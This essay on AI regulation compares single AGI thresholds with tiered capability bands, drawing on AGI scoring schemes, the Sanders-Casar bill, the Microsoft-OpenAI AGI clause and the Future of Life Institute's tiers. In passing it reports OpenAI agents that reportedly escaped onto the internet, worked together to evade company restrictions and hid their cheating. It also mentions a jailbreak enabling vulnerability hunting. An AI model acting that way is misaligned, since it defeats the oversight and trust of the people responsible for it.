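# Score bands or a single AGI line: how legal duties can be attached to AI capability

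## Composite scores, lines and bands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work a person can. Under some proposals for regulating AI, a developer takes on a set of legal duties once its system counts as AGI and owes few or none before then. Other proposals start earlier and add duties as models become more capable, so that a developer must first report on its models, then test them, and later limit who may use them. Both designs need a way to measure capability and a rule that ties the measurement to the duties.

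A legislature that wanted to attach duties to AGI would first have to choose a definition, preferably a numerical one, because researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

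### How the AGI score works

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers such a number. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. Its measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. The theory came out of a century of statistical work on which mental abilities tend to correlate in people.

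They took ten broad abilities from that theory and gave each a weight of 10%. The total is a composite score, which is one number that combines the results of many tests of different abilities. It runs from 0 to 100%, and 100% means AGI.

Each broad ability is made up of narrower ones with their own weights. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth 2 points each. OpenAI's GPT-4 added 4 mathematics points to its total, two for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability, while GPT-5 earned all 10.

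| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
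| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Of the 30 points separating the two models, 10 came from seeing and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 that the team graded could not do at all. Mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing supplied another 17. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, also points to GPT-5's much larger context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories. Both stopped learning when their training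 ended and began each session with no memory of the last.

These figures are out of date, because developers have released many stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues made for the definition still showed only the two original scores. However, the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, announced a public dashboard that tracks the industry's progress toward AGI under this definition in its late 2025 newsletter issue *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. Commentators kept quoting the old number. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cited GPT-5's 57% in 2026 and guessed that GPT-5.4, with software to help it act and remember, would score higher but still fall short of 100%.

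The score also has to be worked out by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, and people then grade a model using the best tests available at the time. Different graders may reach different totals, and readers are left to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable. This looseness makes scientific sense because companies sometimes train models on questions very like those in a published test, and a grader who can reword or replace questions is harder to fool. It would be awkward in a statute, because somebody's grade would have to be the official one.

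Definitions of AGI are easy to change after the fact, but the score resists this well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an appraisal of rival ways to judge AGI claims, notes that the ten abilities come from earlier psychology. A developer therefore cannot quietly drop the ones its system fails. The weights and adapted tests are newer and were made for AI. The appraisal also notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when a person prompts it.

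A model's score can change substantially with the software used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a single test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organizers' standard testing software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A law that specified a score but not the testing set-up would leave room for dispute over which result counts.

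Hendrycks and colleagues use 100% to mean mastery of every ability they test, which is a higher bar than a college degree. The test leaves out physical skills, and they do not offer the score as a forecast of which jobs AI will take over. They warn that the total can mislead, since a model could reach 90% while scoring zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate results along with the total.

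### Open-ended indexes and training compute

Other composite scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, have no maximum and no value marked AGI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index's absolute values as meaningless by themselves. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It puts the original GPT-4 at about 126 and finds that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. A legislature could draw a line at 160, but it would have to justify that number with reasons from outside the index.

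A second difficulty for lawyers is that a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a statistical model estimates the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every test together, using all the results. New results may therefore shift an old model's score slightly, and a developer near a legal line could cross it as a result.

Most AI laws that single out powerful models use training compute rather than scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of words and word-pieces in its training text. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 10 trillion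 words and word-pieces of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training compute has the practical advantage that a company can calculate it before training begins, whereas a capability score requires a model to test. It is also a fair guide to ability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which a range of AI abilities correlated closely with the compute used in the first and largest stage of training. But compute measures only what goes into a model, so two developers can use the same number of operations and get models of different strength if one has better data or methods.

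### Reporting, testing and limits on deployment

These proposals attach three kinds of duty to capability. Reporting duties require a developer to tell a public authority or the public that a model exists, what it can do, or what has gone wrong with it. Testing duties require the developer to examine the model for dangerous abilities or behavior, or to let outsiders do so, usually before release. Deployment limits restrict the model's use, for example by confining it to approved customers, requiring certain safeguards, or forbidding its release.

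Limits on deployment tend to cost a developer most, because they hold back a product it has already paid to build. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. Anthropic also reportedly agreed to notify the government of malicious activity, which amounts to reporting. Also in June, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, after the government asked for a staggered release to leave time for safety evaluations.

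Officials acted because they were worried about cybersecurity, not because of a general score. In Anthropic's case, the worry was one particular jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) that let Fable 5 search for weaknesses in software. The AGI score does not directly measure such dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an AI able to run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or engineer a pandemic as separate from AGI, and say it might arrive earlier or later.

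### One line or several bands

A bright line is a single threshold at which all the main duties start. A band is a range of scores that carries its own duties. A tier is a class of models or developers defined by some other measure, such as training compute or revenue. Laws and company policies often use tiers. A schedule is the full list of bands or tiers, with the duties attached to each.

The table below applies both designs to four invented models. One design has a bright line at an AGI score of 100%. The other has bands that start at 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and no duties apply below 25%.

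| Invented model | AGI score | One line at 100% | Bands from 25, 50, 75 and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | No duties | Reporting |
| B | 60% | No duties | Reporting and testing |
| C | 99% | No duties | Reporting, testing and some limits on deployment |
| D | 100% | Reporting, testing and full limits on deployment | Reporting, testing and full limits on deployment |

The two designs treat Model D the same way but differ on the other three models. Under this invented schedule, GPT-4 would have fallen in the first band with a score of 27%, and GPT-5 in the second with 57%. Neither would have triggered any duties under the single line.

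Models C and D are one point apart. In the AGI score, a system earns one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, so under the single line that skill alone could determine whether a developer has all of the duties or none of them. This is called a cliff effect, where a very small change in the score brings a very large change in duties. Under the bands, moving from C to D adds fewer duties, because C's developer must already report, test and accept some limits.

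However, bands only replace one large cliff with several smaller ones, and a close grading call matters at each boundary. GPT-4 earned 3 points for writing. If a grader had withheld them, it would have scored 24%, just under the first band, and OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

Legal duties can start all at once, when a system crosses a single line, or in steps, as its score rises through a series of bands. A single line places no duties on developers of weaker models and gives lawmakers only one threshold to justify. However, the regulator receives no reports or test results until a system crosses that line, when the heaviest duties all take effect together. Steps would give the regulator this information earlier, but they would also create work for developers whose models may turn out to be harmless, and lawmakers would have to justify each boundary.

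## How a single AGI line works

A law built around a single AGI line has to define AGI, specify who decides whether a system meets the definition, and attach a large consequence to that decision. Two attempts to combine these parts are a bill in the US Congress under which developers could go to prison, and a clause in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI that once governed who could use OpenAI's best technology. Neither uses a composite score.

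### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people at mental work "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This line is lower than the title suggests, because superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than people, and many researchers would call a system that only matches people in this way AGI. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A separate part covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

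The word "match" is important, and other accounts of the bill leave it out. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. An Associated Press report, published by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also describes a system that exceeds human ability.

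Suppose a developer builds a model with an AGI score of exactly 100%, level with a well-educated adult in all ten abilities. Under the summary's wording, the developer would have broken the law. Under the text as Stan describes it, the developer could argue that the model equals people but does not surpass them, and a court would follow the text over the summary. Neither version specifies which humans set the standard, and a system might know more law than the average adult but less than most lawyers.

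A person who violates the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of independent experts, would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to convince a jury that the system met the definition, even if the department had already concluded that it did.

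The bill also has triggers below this line. One would set off a pause on advanced AI, which Stan reports would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 100 billion adjustable values would reach that amount after about 17 trillion words and word-pieces of training text. The pause would start immediately and end when the new department was staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly, as Allison Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

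The other lower trigger is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

| Trigger in the bill | How to tell | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 10²⁵ or more training operations | A pause, then charters and approval before release |
| Precursor abilities | Tests for particular dangers | A ban, or monitoring and removal of the ability (accounts differ) |
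| Superintelligence | Comparison with human performance, or the ability to disempower humanity | A permanent ban, destruction of the system, prison and dissolution |

Accounts differ on the middle row. Casar described the list to reporters as a ban on systems that show these characteristics. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. In their summary, Sanders and Casar have the department monitor models for dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and supervise their removal.

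For companies already selling AI, this difference could matter more than the definition of superintelligence. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement of September 3, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders as *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, supports his objection. It describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own in July and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If the ability to deceive people is enough for a ban, the bill would cover current models as soon as it took effect, but if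 that ability only leads to monitoring and repair, developers could keep the models they managed to fix.

The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

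### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained rights to use its technology, excluding AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft would have no rights to that system or later ones.

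The clause was meant to keep AGI out of an investor's control. But it let one of the two parties with money at stake decide whether AGI had been reached, and the charter's definition gave the board wide discretion. The definition didn't specify what share of work counts as "most", or whether the AI must do that work more cheaply as well as better.

The companies later used a financial threshold. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity. A company could lose money on a system that does everything a person can. Actual profits would also come well after the system did, so anyone applying the test early would have to rely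 on a forecast.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the clause so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced the declaration's effects by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. The panel's finding would still have ended OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030.

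OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue payments now run through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress, so an AGI finding no longer stops them. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). Microsoft is free to compete directly with OpenAI, according to Sweezy (2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

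The clause therefore lost most of its force before anyone used it. Two companies with excellent lawyers and strong reasons to want certainty first changed the definition of AGI, then changed who would decide whether it had been reached, and finally changed the terms so that most of the money no longer depended on it. Businesses can rewrite a term when it becomes awkward because only they have to agree. A statute would be harder to change, but a legislature under pressure from the industry could also postpone a deadline or soften a penalty as AI approached the line.

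### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Greg Brockman suggested that day that it was AGI, and Jensen Huang made his announcement on September 6. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, replied that Huang's post contained no evidence or definitions, and called it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

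The argument could not be settled because nobody had agreed on a test beforehand. Huang sells the chips that Astra runs on, which gives him a reason to announce a milestone. Marcus had helped develop the definition behind the AGI score, but according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he then turned to ten requirements from a bet he had made, several of which sound more like superintelligence.

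The consultancy Forrester had published its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It described AGI as software that can teach itself new skills, work with people and machines, and build its own tools, and it expected a first, "competent" stage between 2026 and 2030. Its analysts decided that Astra had reached this stage. Astra had written its own software tools during unfamiliar games without being told to. It had also learned from its mistakes during a game, although it did not retain what it had learned afterwards. The analysts were less impressed with its collaboration, because current models do not build up shared understanding as a colleague would.

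Forrester's analysts were fairly generous in announcing that AGI was here, since they wrote that Astra was just barely over the bar on two of the three criteria. A grader using the AGI score would probably not have called Astra AGI, because a system that forgets what it learned loses points for long-term memory storage and cannot reach 100%. Publishing the criteria early helped because readers can see exactly where Forrester was lenient. But somebody still has to decide how much is enough to meet a general description such as "self-learning".

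The argument over Astra would have gone differently if it had carried legal consequences. At present, a company gains publicity by suggesting that its model is AGI. Under a ban that covered AGI, the same remark could become evidence in a criminal trial, so executives would be far more careful about making it. Under the old contract clause, OpenAI had a financial reason to say that a model was AGI, and Microsoft had one to deny it. A regulator should therefore expect companies' public statements about AGI to change as soon as a law attaches legal consequences to the term.

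### The case for one line

The simplest argument for a single line is that voters, journalists and company employees can understand and remember a rule against building AGI more easily than a schedule of bands with different duties. A single line may also be cheaper to enforce, because only a handful of companies can build systems near it, and the regulator can concentrate its staff on them and leave everyone else alone. These advantages depend on how the line is defined. An inspector can check a clear number, but regulators and companies would argue over whether a system covers "a broad range of domains".

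A second argument concerns rivals who do not trust each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People pick that place and time because they expect the other person to pick them too, not because either is better in itself. A choice that stands out in this way is now known as a focal point.

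Schelling applied the same reasoning to war. The armies of the Second World War largely avoided poison gas on the battlefield, and he thought it helped that "no gas" is a simple rule. A rule allowing some gas would have had to specify how much, where and against whom, and enemies could hardly have agreed on that without talking. By the same logic, the United States and China might find it easier to agree that neither will build AGI than to negotiate duties for each level of capability below it.

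But Grand Central Station works as a meeting place because everybody knows where it is. The dispute over Astra suggests that people do not yet agree on where AGI begins, so two governments could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Both governments must also want to stop short of the line. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a leader who believes this will try to cross the line first. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements on a ban. Casar said that some opponents, including people in the tech industry, reject a mandatory American pause until such an agreement exists.

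Schelling's gas example also supports a third argument, that a single line is harder to weaken gradually. If a schedule has bands, a company can ask for a small change to one boundary, then another, and no single request looks important enough to fight over. An exception to a complete ban is easier to notice. But the Microsoft–OpenAI clause suggests that a single line can still be weakened, because in 2025 the companies kept the word AGI while changing who would decide whether it had been reached and what would follow.

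#### What the threshold experiments found

Climate change researchers have tested in the laboratory whether a clear threshold helps people cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips to put in a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group put in too few chips, every member lost €15 in a "catastrophe".

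In one version, the players knew that they needed 150 chips. A group could reach this number if each member gave all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. That cost each member €6, returned €7.50, and prevented the €15 loss. Before paying, players could also suggest a target and make a non-binding pledge. Most groups reached the threshold. In another version, the players knew only that a random draw would put the threshold between 100 and 200 chips. They contributed much less, and almost every group suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did far less damage than uncertainty about the threshold.

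An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range 100 chips wide, one more chip within that range cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The catastrophe costs each player €15, so the chip saves its buyer only €0.15 in expected losses, and a selfish player does better to let others pay. If the range is only ten chips wide, the same chip cuts the risk by ten points and saves its buyer €1.50. The buyer comes out ahead when the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

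Barrett and Dannenberg tested uncertainty ranges of different widths in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow, but when it was wide, players rarely trusted each other enough to avoid it, and catastrophe was close to inevitable.

A sharp AGI line set by a legislature may not produce the same cooperation, because the threshold in these games works like a natural tipping point. Once a group falls short, the loss follows automatically, and no player can appeal or lobby against it. A legal line has force only if somebody enforces it, and lawmakers can move it. The players also shared the loss equally, whereas the first company to build AGI might make a fortune while other people carried most of the risk.

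If AI becomes hard to control at some unknown level of ability, setting the legal line at 100% does not reveal what that level is. The experiments do support the narrower claim that developers and governments are more likely to hold back together if they can see how close they are to the threshold and believe that crossing it will hurt them. This favors a measurable line with a credible penalty over a vague one, even if the vague one has a frightening name.

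### The case against one line

Under a single line at 100%, the developer of a model that scores 95% has no duties to the regulator, even though a model can be dangerous well before it is general. The model might have lost the other five points on memory, which matters little for helping with a cyberattack. The regulator would also have no experience with such systems when the first one crossed the line, because it would have had no right to examine earlier ones.

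Supporters can reply that ordinary law still applies below the line and that a legislature can add separate rules for weapons or cyberattacks, as Sanders and Casar do with their pause and their list of precursor abilities. This is a good reply, but adding rules gives up much of the simplicity that made a single line attractive. A legislature could instead set the line lower, perhaps at 80%, which would put duties on more developers and leave the same gap just below the new number. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed several tiers instead of a single line.

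The decision also comes when the most money depends on it, after a company has spent heavily on training a system and wants to start selling it. The cliff effect gives the company a strong reason to dispute every test used to decide whether the system is AGI. Regulators would also face pressure, especially if a foreign competitor were about to release something similar.

A law can reduce this problem by settling the procedure early. It can name the test, the software used to run it, and the people who grade it, and it can require the graders to have no financial ties to the developer. The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement of 2025 did part of this by providing for an expert panel. The panel would not have removed the pressure, but it would have spared the companies an argument about who was entitled to decide.

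A definition is also hard to apply when it describes a result. The second part of the Sanders–Casar definition covers AI able to disempower humanity. Nobody can safely test this by letting a system try. If officials wait for proof, the system will already exist and may have left them unable to act. Even the milder test of matching human performance requires a finished model, and by then a ban on development has already failed.

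Nuclear controls avoid this by regulating the ingredients. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a country could make a bomb. Inspectors can measure plutonium before anyone builds a weapon. For AI, the nearest equivalents are training compute, which a developer can calculate before it starts, and tests for abilities a system would need to escape control, such as copying itself or deceiving its operators. The bill's pause at 10²⁵ operations and its requirement that companies submit plans before development both work this way. However, compute is a much rougher guide to danger than plutonium, because better methods can make up for fewer operations, whereas nobody has found a way to make a nuclear weapon without nuclear material.

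### Experts on red lines

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts what kinds of threshold they wanted. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. They invited 379 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

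The survey used "red line" to mean an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a company puts around it. This is the closest thing in the survey to a single AGI line, since a model either crosses it or doesn't. Respondents supported red lines, with an average of 1.01, and wanted serious consequences for crossing one.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A company that crosses a red line should notify an independent public body | 1.35 |
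| It should pause development and deployment until the model is back under the line | 1.27 |
| Officials and companies should use red lines to decide when to shut down a deployed system | 1.07 |
| Different abilities should have different red lines | 0.97 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

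The experts therefore liked strict lines but wanted several, each for a particular danger. Schuett and colleagues list as examples five red lines that Western and Chinese scientists jointly proposed in March 2024. Under these, no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently deceive its makers or regulators about any of these. None of the five depends on how the system performs overall. The list is closer to the precursor abilities in the Sanders–Casar bill than to the bill's definition of superintelligence.

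Respondents shared the worry about who decides. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest rating in the survey (1.54), behind only the demand that outsiders be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or AI companies (0.79) for checking whether a system has crossed a threshold.

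These results are weaker evidence against an AGI line than they may seem. The survey did not ask about AGI or a composite score, and someone could reject a single compute threshold because compute is a poor measure without objecting to single lines in general. The survey also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, an omission that Schuett and colleagues acknowledge may have nudged respondents toward them. Respondents were also unsure how many levels they wanted. They rated having at least two tiers of training compute thresholds at only 0.24, and almost 14% said they did not know.

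## How a schedule of bands works

A schedule of bands needs a rule for moving a model up and a list of duties for each step. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) provides both in a single table. It sets a system's risk tier, from zero to three, by counting how many of three traits the system has to a high degree, rather than by using a composite score. Tier four depends on computing power alone.

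### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The three traits are autonomy, generality and intelligence, whose initials spell AGI. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complicated real-world actions without much human supervision, as a self-driving car or a trading bot does. It is strongly general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some its developer never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

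| Tier | Trigger | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong trait | None | None |
| 1 | One strong trait | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming |
| 2 | Two strong traits | Registration with a national authority | Authorities approve the company's estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | All three traits (AGI) | A national authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system is secure, controllable and hard to misuse, with an off switch nobody can remove |
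| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. The auditors would do this both from the outside and with access to the system's inner workings. The Institute models tier 2 on the American nuclear industry, where government experts approve a plant only if the company's study puts the risk of a meltdown below one in a million a year.

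The Institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in tier 1 because it beats every human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. It also puts GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in tier 1, because GPT-3 could attempt many tasks but was often wrong. OpenAI's o3 was just as general, but it also reasoned at a human level and answered doctoral-level science questions, so it gets a second point and goes into tier 2.

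The Institute's examples for each trait can be used to place two more systems. GPT-4 counts as general but not as autonomous or intelligent, so it would share tier 1 with the much weaker GPT-3. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games, counts as both general and intelligent. It would share tier 2 with o3, and DeepMind would have to register it and estimate its risk of causing major harm. Counting traits is easy to explain, but it doesn't measure how strong each trait is or what a system can do with it. MuZero and o3 would be in the same tier, though few people would consider a program that plays games as risky as a model with doctoral-level skills in biology.

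### Two bright lines inside the schedule

The Institute's top tier is itself a bright line. A model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations would be illegal whatever its traits, so the ban would cover even a huge weather model. Just below that line, a developer's duties still depend on the model's traits. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 1 trillion adjustable values would reach the line after about 167 trillion words and word-pieces of training text. The limit for running a system is 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. Only an international agreement could lift the ban.

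The consequence of crossing this line has already changed once. In an earlier table from the Future of Life Institute (2023), a developer that reached 10²⁷ operations had to get its safety plan approved before training and then prove to an international agency that the model was safe. By 2025, the Institute wanted a prohibition at the same threshold.

Another bright line, between tiers 2 and 3, falls at AGI. In tier 2 a company has to estimate a risk, while in tier 3 it has to prove mathematically that its system is controllable, including that the system will never resist being turned off. Engineers use this method, called formal verification, on small programs whose correct behavior they can state exactly. Nobody has managed it for a large language model, whose behavior comes from billions of numbers that no person wrote. The Institute hopes that AI will soon write ordinary programs together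 with proofs that they work, so that companies can deploy those programs in place of the model. Until then, a third point amounts to a ban on release.

This would affect more products today than it would have in February 2025. The Institute did not count o3 as autonomous, which kept it in tier 2. But the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own in July 2026 needed little supervision. If the model behind them also matches experts across a broad range of tasks, it belongs in tier 3, and OpenAI could not sell it.

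Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Institute, proposes a softer version of the same tiers in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. A company with a tier 3 system would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The evidence could fall short of a proof. Aguirre is stricter about autonomy, because he also counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Otherwise a developer could sell a model in a lower tier and leave customers to add the software that lets it act on its own.

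If a system has all three traits, Aguirre would also make its developer pay for any harm it causes, even if the developer was not at fault. The developer could avoid this liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre's schedule therefore has several steps for safety duties but only one main line for liability, again at AGI.

### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. Level 0 covers tools without AI, such as a calculator. Levels 1 to 5 compare a system with people, and from level 2 upward those people are adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

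| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
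| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

AlphaFold is at the highest performance level in Morris and colleagues' scheme but in the second-lowest tier of the Institute's schedule. The placements are consistent because Morris and colleagues rate its skill at one task, while the Institute judges how hard it would be to control. A legislature that attached duties to the performance levels would have to keep the narrow and general columns separate, or it would regulate AlphaFold like a superintelligence.

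A general system's level is the highest one it meets or exceeds on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level but was at the emerging level for most other work, so it counted as an "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. A court would need an exact share, even though researchers don't. Without one, the developer of a system that reached the 50th percentile on 85 tasks out of 100 would not know whether the system was at level 1 or level 2.

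The levels carry no legal duties. Morris and colleagues wanted each level to come with its own tests and a list of the risks that appear there. They also grade autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. In their view, greater capability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it, and a company may deploy a very strong model only as a consultant. A law based on this idea could attach some duties to how a company uses a model. The Institute's tiers cannot easily do that, because they define autonomy as a fixed trait of the system.

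If the levels became law, somebody would also have to maintain them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests, which remain tied to the company that wrote them. So far the changes have been harmless, such as renaming level 4, which used to be called "Virtuoso". But if legal duties depended on the levels, changing a level's percentile would change the duties of DeepMind and its competitors. The tests are also unfinished. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing tests miss parts of human thinking and lack sound comparisons with human performance.

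### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a complete law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, and offered it to Congress as a model (*Release*, 2024). The act sorts AI systems into four tiers of concern and would create a new federal agency to administer the tiers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the act section by section in *RTFB*.

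A system starts in the low-concern tier if its final training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, and its developer has no duties. At 10²⁴ operations, it moves to the medium-concern tier, and the developer must register a training plan that covers the system's purpose, the location of the training and the maximum compute. The developer must also test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark, it moves to the high-concern tier, and the developer must stop training and report the result.

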